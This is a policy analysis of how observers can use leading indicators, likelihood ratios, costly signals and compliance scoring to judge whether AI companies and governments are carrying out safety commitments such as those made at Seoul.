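# Leading indicators of whether AI safety commitments are being carried out

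## From promise to practice: what it means to carry out a commitment

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by a government or a company to take a stated action on AI safety. Some commitments have the force of law, but many of the best known are voluntary. Governments have promised to set up institutes that test AI models, to fund research and to pass legislation. Companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. Governments and companies have acted on some of these promises, but others remain paper commitments, which were announced or written down but never followed by action.

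It can take years to tell from results whether a commitment is being carried out, and by then the answer may be of little use. People who depend on a commitment therefore look for leading indicators, which are signals that appear before the result is known and change the odds of delivery. A budget, a newly hired director and a delayed product are all candidates. A lagging indicator measures the result itself, after the fact. No large study has yet tested leading indicators against outcomes for AI commitments, so much of the reasoning about them relies on older research into why public programmes and company policies do or do not get carried out.

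### What companies and governments promised at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and Britain co-chaired, AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI. The others are Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax joined later. A "frontier" model here is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones in existence.

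The only commitment with a deadline was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework sets rules for how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do at set thresholds. Eight numbered paragraphs describe the practices behind the framework. Under the first five, a company assesses risks before it deploys a model, defines the level of risk it would find intolerable, explains how it will stay below that level, and keeps investing in its ability to do all this. Paragraph IV contains the hardest promise, which is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk under the threshold. Paragraph VI requires the company to assign internal roles, responsibilities and "sufficient resources". The last two cover openness to outsiders, except for information that is dangerous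 or commercially sensitive. The companies may change their approach if they say so publicly and give reasons.

Anyone can check online whether a company published a framework on time. Compliance with Paragraph IV is harder to check, because the paragraph applies only in an extreme case, and the company itself largely decides where the threshold lies and whether a model has crossed it.

Governments also made statements at Seoul. In the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union "affirm the importance of international coordination and collaboration" on the science of AI safety. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the declaration also called for a larger international network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced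 models and study their risks. A commitment begins when a particular government goes beyond affirming that something is important and announces that it will take a specific action, such as opening an institute or bringing in a law. It has then undertaken to give somebody a mandate, find the money, hire people who can test frontier models and obtain access to those models. For a law, it must also get a bill through the legislature and appoint someone to enforce it.

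A company can carry out most of its commitments on its own authority, but a government usually needs action from a legislature, a finance ministry and several departments. To test models before release, it also needs the companies' cooperation.

### The chain from statement to result

Between the announcement and the result lie several steps, and both kinds of promiser have to take them in roughly the same order.

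| Link | A company that promised a safety framework | A government that promised a safety institute |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Signs the commitment | Announces the institute |
| Assigned responsibility | Names the person who decides whether a model is safe to release | Gives a department the mandate and appoints a director |
| Money and people | Pays for testers, computing time and security staff | Pays out a budget and hires researchers |
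| Working procedure | Tests each new model and puts the findings before the person who decides | Obtains access to models and tests them |
| Action when it costs something | Delays or withholds a model that fails | Reports a danger that a large company, or a minister, would rather not hear about |
| Result | Severe risks stay below the threshold | The government learns of dangers in time to act |

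Public policy researchers have placed the start of implementation quite far along this chain. In *The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), a paper on how American programmes succeed or fail, implementation starts only once a legislature has passed the law and committed the funds, or a court has ruled. On that view, a signing ceremony comes before implementation. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House, centred on independent audits and internal controls, as Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On the day of signing, the pledge was at the first link of the chain. To go further, a company needs its own equivalent of legislation, namely a decision by someone with authority, backed by a budget.

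California lawmakers seem to have had the same gap in mind when they made writing safety rules and following them separate duties. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the state's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework.

Even a company's written rules can omit part of what it promised. METR reviewed the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contain both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six lack at least one part of the paragraph IV promise they were supposed to put into effect.

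Whether a signal is leading or lagging depends on the promise. If a company promised to publish a framework, the published framework is the result itself. If it promised to withhold a dangerous model, the same document is an early and rather distant sign, since the company could publish it and then assign nobody to apply it. Most leading indicators come from the steps that follow, from assigning responsibility to having a working procedure. Keeping the promise when it requires a sacrifice comes later and is stronger evidence. A commitment is implemented when the promiser is taking the promised action, including when that requires a sacrifice, so a company that delays a profitable model because the model failed a test is already carrying out its promise. The delay is also a leading indicator of how the company will treat its next model, but such occasions are rare and outsiders may never hear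 of them.

Outcomes are the least helpful evidence of whether AI commitments are being carried out. Many commitments aim to prevent a catastrophe, but in most years even a careless company would probably not cause one. This is one reason people who grade promises tend to look at conduct. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored companies on what they had disclosed doing, and the G7 Research Group in Toronto grades summit pledges by the actions governments take to implement them.

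### Four ways to fail

Whoever makes a commitment may never start on it, start and then stall, rewrite it to require less, or falsify the evidence that it was carried out. An observer who looks for the wrong signs will miss the failure.

When a company never starts work on a commitment, there is almost no evidence beyond the announcement, so the failure becomes visible only once a deadline passes. The Seoul commitments set such a deadline for publishing a safety framework. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Two more are harder to classify, because IBM summarised its existing governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness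 in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories failed to honour the promise, which matches METR's list only if IBM and Samsung count as failures. This doesn't prove that the eight did no work, since a company may have internal rules that it has not shown anyone, but such a company has still broken its promise to publish.

A stalled commitment shows signs of early work, such as a consultation paper, a budget line and an advertisement for a director, and then no further activity. For some time it looks the same as a commitment that is progressing slowly. Only interim deadlines make it possible to tell the two apart, so a commitment with a single distant deadline can stay stalled for years before anyone has grounds to complain.

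Rewriting leaves the best record, because there are two texts to compare. METR's *Published company policies* has nine versions of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4, with version 3.0 dated February 2026. A new version number shows only that the company changed something. The new version may well be stricter than the old one, so somebody has to read both to find out. The Seoul text explicitly allows revision if the reasons are made public. It does not allow silent changes, which an observer without a copy of the earlier wording could easily overlook.

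Falsified compliance, where evidence of implementation is untrue or staged, is hard to detect because it leaves records similar to those of real compliance, such as test results, staff lists and perhaps a certificate. Reading more of what the promiser publishes will not help. Evidence of the falsification has to come from a source the promiser does not control, such as an inspector who repeats the tests or an employee who saw what happened.

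The categories can overlap. A government that has missed a deadline may rewrite its promise to match what it has done, and then report that it kept the promise.

### The arithmetic of joint action

Promises can stall even when nobody opposes them. The classic study is *Implementation* (1973), by the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky. They followed a US Economic Development Administration project in Oakland, California, to build an aircraft hangar and a terminal and lease the terminal to a company that would hire minority workers. The agency had its money, local people seemed to support the project and there was little conflict. *The EDA in Oakland* (O'Toole, 2011), a review of the book's influence, recounts that after several years almost none of the project had been carried out. Pressman and Wildavsky found causes "of a prosaic and everyday character": too many people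 had to agree to too many things, and then keep agreeing.

They turned this into a calculation. Suppose a project needs *n* separate agreements, each has the same probability *p* of coming through, and none affects the others. The chance that all of them come through is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With 70 agreements, the results are startling:

- if each agreement is 80% likely, the project has a chance of about 0.00000016, or one in six million;
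- at 95% each, the chance is 2.8%;
- at 99% each, it is 49%.

So even near-certainty at every step gives the project no better than a coin toss.

The standard objection is that the agreements are not independent and that refusals are seldom final. If all 70 depend on whether one minister wants the project, and the minister is 80% likely to want it, the project's chance is 80%. If the promiser can ask up to three times for each agreement, with an 80% chance every time, the chance of getting each one rises to 99.2%, and the whole project's chance rises from one in six million to 57%. People also bundle several approvals into one, or win over a few important participants so that the rest follow. Alexander's *Improbable Implementation* (1989) went further, concluding that the probabilities had no empirical basis and that the model fits only one special case of implementation. O'Toole adds that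 the theory was fitted to the Oakland story after the fact.

These objections rule out using the numbers as forecasts, but they don't refute the more modest point that goodwill at the top and money in the budget are not enough to ensure delivery when many others still have to act. The arithmetic also shows why progress along the chain is informative. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five links after a statement has an 80% chance once the one before it is in place. On the day of the announcement, the promise has a 33% chance of reaching its result. Once the promiser has assigned responsibility and supplied money and people, three links remain and the chance is 51%.

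When someone refuses an agreement that a project needs, the people running it can shrink the project so that it needs fewer agreements. This can save a useful part of a promise, but it also reduces what the commitment requires. Governments have more agreements to collect, so they probably stall more often, while companies can amend their own rules and probably rewrite their commitments more often. This is a guess based on how governments and companies make decisions, and nobody seems to have counted how often either happens.

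### Decoupling

The participants in the project Pressman and Wildavsky studied wanted it but could not get it done. Other research examines organisations that have every formal element in place but carry on much as before, which sociologists call decoupling.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the original account. Society comes to expect a proper organisation to have certain departments, policies and procedures. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, whether or not they improve its work. But general rules fit badly with particular daily tasks, and enforcing them strictly would cause trouble and expose the mismatch. So the organisation keeps the formal structure, lets the work proceed separately, and relies on everyone's good faith. Its goals become vague, as when hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, "treat, not cure, patients".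 Managers keep inspection to a minimum because it would reveal the gap between structure and work, and outside bodies often cooperate by taking credentials at face value.

Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where outputs are hard to appraise, as in schools, government bureaucracies and research units. AI safety work fits that description well, and its goals are often vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines twelve company frameworks and concludes that loose wording makes it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. This vagueness is consistent with decoupling but does not establish it, since companies in a young field may not yet know what to specify.

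Decoupling does not imply bad faith either. Meyer and Rowan thought that the confidence people show in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent" and may even bring out their best efforts. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Some responses were deliberate, while others emerged from uncoordinated local decisions. Firms can also have an incentive to decouple. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a mathematical model of companies that sell AI systems and organisations that use them. In the model, visible compliance with little reduction of risk is the rational choice when detection is weak and switching suppliers is expensive. This outcome can therefore arise without confusion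 or incompetence, but the model does not show how common it is.

The gap discussed so far is between policy and practice. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) argued that another gap, between means and ends, had become more prevalent and more consequential. In this case, an organisation does what its policy requires, but the policy does not achieve its purpose. For example, a company might run every test in its framework on every model, on time and with qualified staff, while the tests fail to detect the ability they are meant to find. The company has implemented its commitment by any reasonable definition, but the public is no safer. Bromley and Powell expected this gap where it is unclear how means relate to ends, and they described how internal structures then grow more complex, reform never ends, and resources drift away from the core goal. From outside,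 several of those symptoms look like diligence. A growing compliance department and a framework in its ninth version might belong to a company that is learning, or to one that has lost sight of what the rules were for. Signals of implementation cannot distinguish the two, because they are evidence of whether a company is doing what it promised, not of whether the promise was a good one.

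## How to tell whether a signal is informative

A signal that a commitment is being carried out is stronger the less often it would appear if nobody were carrying it out. A government that has promised an AI safety institute will probably issue press releases about its progress, but governments also issue press releases about stalled programmes, so they are weak evidence. Heuer, in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), a guide for intelligence analysts, compares such evidence to a fever, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but a poor guide to which illness it is, because so many illnesses cause one. He calls evidence "diagnostic" if it changes the relative likelihood of the competing explanations. He warns that analysts who look only for support for their favourite explanation usually find plenty, and may not notice that most of it fits the alternatives equally well.

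### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how informative a signal is. It is the probability of seeing the signal if the commitment is being carried out, divided by the probability of seeing it otherwise. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information. *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick's account of research at the CIA, gives the example of foreign troops moving to a border. If an analyst thinks the move is twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, the ratio is 2.

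Bayes' theorem is the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It is simplest when written with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. The prior odds reflect what an observer believed before seeing the signal, and the best source for them is a base rate, such as the share of past summit or election pledges that governments carried out.

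In the CIA trials, analysts judged only the likelihood ratios and a computer used them to update the odds, because some psychologists had found that people appraise a single piece of evidence better than they sum up a large body of it. Critics objected that analysts would never agree on exact figures. Zlotnick answered that analysts who write "probably" and "very likely" disagree just as much, only less visibly. The same defence applies to AI commitments, since two people who put the likelihood ratio for a new budget line at 2 and at 10 can at least see what they disagree about.

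### A worked example

Suppose a government has promised to set up an institute to test AI models, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. The probabilities below are made up for illustration.

| Signal | Probability if the promise is being carried out | Probability if it is not | Ratio if the signal appears | Ratio if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release reporting progress | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
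| Contract awarded within a year | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 0.44 |
| Senior posts filled | 0.70 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.40 |

The press release alone raises the observer's estimate from 50% to 51%, the filled posts alone raise it to 74%, and the contract alone raises it to 86%. If all three appear and are independent of one another, the observer multiplies their ratios (1.06 × 2.8 × 6 = 17.7), which raises the estimate to about 95%.

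The absence of a signal is also evidence. The chance of finding no contract is 0.40 if the government is delivering and 0.90 if it is not, so the ratio for a missing contract is 0.40 divided by 0.90, or 0.44. An observer who sees the press release but finds neither a contract nor filled posts multiplies 1.06 for the press release by 0.44 for the missing contract and 0.40 for the unfilled posts, which gives about a 16% chance that the government is delivering. An observer who checked only the press release would put that chance at 51%.

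The result also depends on the prior odds. If governments had kept only one in five comparable promises, those odds would be 0.25. The contract alone would raise the probability to 60%, and all three signals together would raise it to 82%.

The figure of 95% is probably too high, because a government that awards a contract usually needs officials to manage it, so contracts and filled posts tend to appear together. Zlotnick describes how this kind of overlap weakens evidence. Before an invasion, the hypothesis "no invasion" covers both a large power that is bullying its neighbour and one that is leaving it alone. After weeks of threats and military alerts, the only believable form of "no invasion" is bullying, and a bullying power moves troops to the border almost as readily as an invading one. The troop movements therefore have a ratio close to 1, though they seem telling in hindsight. "Not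 being carried out" similarly covers governments that have done nothing and governments that have started work and will stall. A contract nearly rules out the idle governments, which leaves those that will stall, and many of them will have filled their senior posts. If the posts contribute a ratio of only 1.5 once the observer knows about the contract, the total is 9.5 and the probability is about 90%.

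Some events also influence delivery instead of just reflecting it. Zlotnick's example is President Kennedy's public warnings in 1962 against placing Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy was more likely to issue them if missiles were on the way, so an analyst updating mechanically would have raised the odds of missiles, even though the warnings were meant to lower them. Press criticism of a company that is slow to publish its test results poses the same problem, because it may prompt the company to publish. As a shortcut in such cases, Zlotnick suggests that the analyst imagine even odds before the event, directly estimate the odds after it, and use that estimate as the likelihood ratio.

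### How little a small sample proves

Ideally the ratios would come from counting. Suppose a researcher examined ten implemented commitments and ten paper commitments, and found a contract within a year in six of the first group and one of the second. The ratio is again 6, but the 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from roughly 0.9 to 41. The standard way to calculate it is to take the logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, and convert back. The standard error here is √(1/6 − 1/10 + 1/1 − 1/10), or 0.98. For an observer who began at even odds, the interval for the probability that a commitment with a contract is being implemented runs from 47% to 98%, so the contract could be anything from worthless to nearly conclusive as evidence.

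Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the single paper commitment that had a contract. If two paper commitments had contracts, the ratio would drop to 3, and if none did, it would be infinite. A hundred cases of each kind, with contracts in 60 and 10, would narrow the interval to between 3.3 and 11, but nobody has that many comparable AI commitments. The Seoul summit's twenty company signatories watch one another, so they are not independent cases. For now, a ratio for an AI commitment is a judgement, so it makes more sense to sort signals into strong, moderate and negligible than to estimate precise ratios.

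### Why some signals are hard to fake

When counts are lacking, the best guide to a signal's strength is whether a promiser who doesn't intend to deliver would find it too burdensome to send. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which began the economic study of this idea, analyzes how an employer can learn from a qualification when nobody can observe a worker's ability directly.

In Spence's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5. The employer pays 2 to anyone with the required education and 1 to everyone else. If the employer requires 1.5 units, a less productive worker who studied would keep only 0.5, less than the wage of 1 for not studying. A more productive worker who studies keeps 1.25, so only the more productive workers study, and the qualification separates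 the two groups. If the employer requires only 0.8 units, the less productive workers also gain by studying, because they keep 1.2, and the qualification no longer separates the groups. The requirement has to be between 1 and 2 units to separate them.

A signal is informative when it is harder for an insincere actor to send than for a sincere one. Its expense alone proves nothing. A lavish summit costs a sincere government as much as an insincere one, so hosting it does little to separate them. Giving outside inspectors unrestricted access to test records carries little risk for a company that ran its tests, but could ruin one that did not.

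Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a threat or commitment believable. They can sink costs, by paying for something such as mobilising troops before anything happens, or tie their hands, by arranging to suffer at home if they later back down. In Fearon's model leaders never bluff with either type of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged, though, that the logic ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. Slantchev's *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) points out that mobilisation both sinks costs and ties hands, because it costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. In a model that includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible. A costly signal therefore deserves a high but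 finite likelihood ratio.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. Instalment costs fall in the future whatever the signaller does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. Reducible costs fall at once, but the signaller can recover some of them by following through. Quek also distinguishes announcing a base, which only points to future spending that may never happen, from building one, which uses up money now. In his experiments, high-cost signals of all four kinds improved credibility, but participants found low-cost signals more credible than free ones only when the costs were reducible. The experiments measured how cost affects what people believe, not whether anyone kept a promise, so they leave open how far audiences are right to respond to cost.

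CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples of sunk costs include large investments in testing facilities, and its examples of instalment costs include systems that keep account of the chips in data centres. It treats investment in AI models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost. It also classes public commitments to test models as tying hands, which seems too generous because a public promise ties a company's hands only if someone will notice a breach and penalise the company for it. At least six of the twenty Seoul signatories have not produced the safety framework they promised, and they were evidently able to bear any damage to their reputations.

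Even heavy spending can fail to distinguish sincere promises from insincere ones. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States might convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sunk costs are a poor signal because an aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from seeming harmless until it is strong enough to act, so it will match whatever the restrained state spends. Similarly, if a reputation for safety keeps regulators away, an AI company that plans to cut corners may value that reputation more than a careful company does, and may fund an impressive safety team to get it. Penalties that apply only if a promise is broken avoid this problem, but they have to exceed what the promiser would gain by breaking it.

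### Other tests of a signal

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) assesses signals by how difficult they are to send without performing the associated action, how context shapes their meaning, and how perverse incentives change that meaning. For AI commitments, the most important test is how hard a signal is to fake, but a signal that is hard to fake can still be useless if it comes too late or outsiders cannot see it.

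Early signals are usually weaker evidence than late ones. A ministerial speech proves little, and a completed series of tests, which proves much more, may come after the models are already on sale. The most useful signals arrive while a legislature, a journalist or a customer can still do something about a failure. Signals also go out of date. Zlotnick notes that the Soviet Union's public assurances in 1962 about its military aid to Cuba could at best have described its policy at the time, since governments reconsider. Patell and Guest see the same problem with costly signals, because the people in charge can be replaced or change their minds afterwards. A contract signed under one minister is weaker evidence about the promise once another minister has taken over, so an observer should date each signal and reassess it after a change of leadership.

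Outsiders can use only the signals they can observe. Whether a company's head of safety could really stop a launch is among the most informative facts about its commitment, but people outside the company seldom learn it. They have to rely on a public substitute, such as a published decision procedure, which will be less informative.

Poor visibility also makes a missing signal less informative. Heuer suggests four possible reasons why expected evidence has not appeared: the event did not happen, it is not normally observable, someone is concealing it, or nobody looked. In the worked example, a missing contract had a ratio of 0.44, assuming the observer would see any contract that existed. If outsiders learn of only half of all contracts, seeing one still has a ratio of 6 (0.30 divided by 0.05), but seeing none has a ratio of 0.74 (0.70 divided by 0.95). Secrecy therefore protects promisers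 who have done nothing, because it weakens the evidence against them. Disclosures that the law requires by a certain date are valuable partly because their absence is hard to explain away.

Signals can be less independent than they seem. Five news reports based on one press release count as one signal. The best combinations come from different people with different motives, such as a treasury's spending record and a company's statement that the institute has tested its model. Several weak signals can together be strong evidence. Pherson Associates' training slides for analysts, *Indicators* (2012), list signs of an illegal drug laboratory, including sealed windows, exhaust fans running in cold weather and large purchases of acetone. Each sign has an innocent explanation, but few innocent households would show them all.

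### Checking indicators against every outcome

The same slides describe a way of weeding out poor indicators before anyone relies on them. The analyst writes a set of mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a grid and the candidate indicators down the side, and then rates how likely each indicator is to appear in each scenario. Pherson Associates advise dropping indicators with few "unlikely" or "highly unlikely" ratings, since they point to several futures at once. For the promised institute, the ratings might look like this (they are judgements, offered as an example):

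| Indicator | Carried out | Stalled | Never started | Falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister repeats the promise | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Institute buys computing time | Highly likely | Likely | Highly unlikely | Likely |
| Institute publishes test results on schedule | Likely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Likely |
| Outside scientists repeat a test and get the same result | Likely | Unlikely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |

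The minister's statement can be discarded as a signal. The purchase of computing time is good evidence that work has begun but poor evidence that it will continue, so an observer worried about stalling needs a signal from a later stage. Only the repeated test is strong evidence against falsification. If the grid had contained only two columns, "carried out" and "not carried out", the purchase would have looked like a strong signal in general, and an observer might have kept relying on it long after the danger had shifted from inaction to delay.

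Heuer's method uses a similar grid but emphasizes disproof. It is easy to list many facts consistent with a hypothesis, while one solid fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it. An observer who believes a company is keeping its promise should therefore look hardest for evidence that it isn't, such as a model released before the promised tests had finished. Heuer also warns against dismissing deception because no evidence of it has turned up, since a competent deceiver leaves little to find.

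### Pairing leading and lagging measures

Chemical plants have dealt with a related problem for decades, because their worst accidents are rare and a plant can go for years without a disaster while its safety equipment decays. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises operators to use two measures for each important safety control. The leading indicator comes from a routine check that people are doing what the control requires. The lagging indicator records when the control fails to achieve its purpose, including near misses. HSE calls this combination "dual assurance". It does not think audits are enough, because they may be too infrequent to catch rapid decline and auditors may check that the right systems exist without checking that they work.

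Hopkins (2009), in *Thinking about process safety indicators*, shows that the guidance uses its terms inconsistently. An alarm that fails a routine test is a leading indicator under one of the guidance's definitions but a lagging indicator in one of its examples. He finds it more useful to separate three measurements: the share of scheduled tests that staff carried out, the share of alarms that failed those tests, and the number of alarms that failed in real use. A plant can carry out every scheduled test and still have many alarms that do not work.

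Hopkins's scheme also applies to a company that has promised to test its models before release. An observer can ask what share of new models the company tested on time, how often its safeguards failed in the tests, and how often outsiders found dangerous behaviour after release that the tests had missed. If the company tested every model on time but often missed dangerous behaviour, that would point to the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described. Observers should interpret these counts carefully, since a company that looks harder will find more failures.

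Hopkins also argues that it matters whether the events a measure counts are frequent enough to yield a meaningful rate, not whether the measure is called leading or lagging. When events are years apart, one occurrence does not show that safety is getting worse, so an observer has to count something more common. The events must also belong to the kind of risk being assessed. Before its explosion, the Esso gas plant at Longford in Australia had an impeccable record on injuries that kept people off work, but it managed its major hazards badly. Similarly, a chatbot's low rate of rude or biased answers is little evidence that its developer is keeping a promise to guard against catastrophic misuse.

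### What happens once an indicator is public

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government tries to use it for control. Goodhart's law originally concerned monetary policy, but people now apply it to any measure that becomes a target. Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, adds that the more people base decisions on a social indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. The usual example is schools that teach to the test, where scores rise without a matching rise in learning and untested subjects lose time.

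Both effects are likely with AI commitments. If observers announce that they look for a contract within a year, governments with no serious plans can award a small one. Suppose 30% of undelivered promises then have a contract, up from 10%. The likelihood ratio falls from 6 to 2, which is the loss Goodhart described. An observer who began at even odds and sees a contract should now be 67% confident that the promise will be delivered, instead of 86%. Campbell's worry would come true if a company moved its safety researchers from testing models to writing the documents that scorecards count. Pherson Associates list "Targets learn your indicators and adapt" among the standing challenges of working with indicators.

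Rotating the indicators makes them harder to fake, because those who made the commitments cannot prepare for them. But it also prevents comparison from one year to the next, and leaves too few cases to estimate how much more often each indicator appears when commitments are being carried out than when they aren't. This is a serious drawback for AI commitments, where cases are already scarce.

A private investor can keep the indicators secret without harm, but if a public scorecard grades companies on hidden criteria, the companies can't contest their grades and readers can't check them. Secrecy also loses a benefit of publishing a standard, since some companies will meet it simply because it exists.

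Auditing keeps the indicator public and checks whether the activity it reports is genuine. If auditors exposed half of the token contracts in the example, the ratio would recover from 2 to 3. It would recover fully only if they caught every one, and auditors need access, money and independence from the organisation they inspect. An observer can keep the useful part of secrecy by publishing the indicator but not the sample to be checked. A company would then know that inspectors may ask for the complete test records of one of its models, but not which model or when.

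Of the three, auditing with a hidden sample looks the most promising for AI commitments, though few outsiders have the access to do it. Observers without access can define the indicator more tightly, so that imitating it takes nearly as much effort as delivering. For example, they could count only a contract for enough computing time to test every model covered by the promise, instead of any contract, which could be a token purchase. A government that pays for that much computing time has already done a good part of what it promised.

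### Choosing indicators for one commitment

The procedure below takes a government that has promised an institute to test frontier models before their release.

1. Rewrite the promise as an action with a date, for example "by the end of next year, the institute tests every new frontier model from the five largest developers before release". If the official wording is too vague for this, record that, because nobody will be able to show a breach.
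2. Decide how to measure the result before looking for early signals, as HSE advises. Here it could be the share of eligible models that the institute tested before release, together with the number of serious dangers that others found afterwards.
3. List the ways the promise could fail. The institute might never open, open and then stall, quietly narrow its task to a few willing companies, or publish reports on tests it did not properly run.
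4. Write down a base rate from comparable promises, with a range, before examining any evidence about this one.
5. Go through the chain from assigned responsibility to working procedure and list what an outsider could see at each link. Estimate how probable each item is if the government is delivering and under each kind of failure, and drop the items that are about equally probable throughout.
6. Put the remaining items through the tests of cost, lead time, visibility, absence and independence. Four to six indicators are probably enough, provided that they come from different links and that the government does not control all of the sources. Confirmation from a developer that the institute has tested its model would be a good one to include.
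7. Give every indicator a date by which it should have appeared, and decide in advance what its absence will mean. Otherwise it is tempting to excuse each delay as it comes.
8. Update the odds as signals arrive or fail to arrive, and give less weight to those that overlap. Then remove the strongest signal and see what is left, since Heuer recommends asking how the conclusion would change if a critical item were wrong. Without the contract, the 95% in the worked example falls to 75%.
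9. Review the list at least once a year and after any change of minister or director. Replace indicators that governments have learned to imitate, but keep the old results so that the next person to set a ratio has some cases to count.

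## What past summit, climate and election pledges show

AI commitments are too few and too recent to give reliable likelihood ratios, but researchers have tracked older kinds of promises for decades. The largest collection of tracked promises comes from summits of the G7 (seven rich democracies plus the European Union) and the G20 (which adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil). Climate researchers have rated national net-zero targets, and political scientists have checked whether parties kept their election pledges. This work provides usable base rates but is less helpful for deciding which early signals to trust, because most of the summit research examines how promises were worded rather than what governments did in the months afterward.

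### How the G7 Research Group scores compliance

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has reported every year since 1996 on whether members kept the promises they made at the previous summit. Its volunteers follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), which also covers the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies. They first identify the commitments in the summit documents. A statement counts if it is discrete, precise, politically binding, about future action and addressed to the members themselves. Statements that only "welcome" something or recognise its importance do not count.

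The group then chooses a set of priority commitments, recently 20 a year, and gives every member one of three scores on each:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance;
- 0 for partial compliance, work in progress, or a failure caused by something outside the executive's control;
- −1 for no compliance, or for action that goes against the promise.

Normally, only actions taken between one summit and the next count, which gives governments about a year. For longer promises, analysts calculate how much each member should have done by the next summit. If leaders promised in 2020 to mobilise $100 billion by 2025, each member would have to raise its share of $20 billion in the first year. These interim deadlines let observers notice stalling before the final deadline.

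A member gets −1 when analysts have searched everywhere and found no evidence of action. A government that works in secret therefore scores the same as one that does nothing, which is harsh but keeps members from gaining an advantage through secrecy. A member that had already done what the summit promised gets +1 as long as it does not backslide, so a full score does not always mean that the summit changed anything.

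The group publishes averages as percentages by adding 1 to the score and dividing by 2, which turns a 0 (partial compliance) into 50%. The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives an average of 80% for 20 of the 148 commitments that leaders made in Canada in June 2025. Of the report's 160 individual scores, 106 (66%) are for full compliance, 45 are for partial compliance and nine are for none, so the 80% average is not the share of promises that members kept.

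The long-run figures are similar. In *AI for Global Governance*, Rapson and Kirton found that G7 members had fully met 62% of their commitments (based on 5,994 scores) and G20 members 54% (based on 7,940). These are better base rates than the published averages because they don't count partly completed work.

### A ranking of government actions

In 2020 John Kirton, who directs the research group, added a shallow-to-deep scale of domestic actions to the manual. The right-hand column gives invented examples for a government that has promised an AI safety institute.

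| Step | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verbal reaffirmation | An official, minister or leader repeats the promise | A minister mentions the institute in a speech |
| 2. Assigned follow-up | Makes a particular official responsible | A department puts a senior official in charge |
| 3. Attendance | Sends someone to a relevant meeting or joins a body | The minister goes to an AI summit |
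| 4. Money | Assigns a budget or changes fiscal policy | The treasury funds the institute for three years |
| 5. Personnel | Assigns staff or creates an office | The institute hires people to test models |
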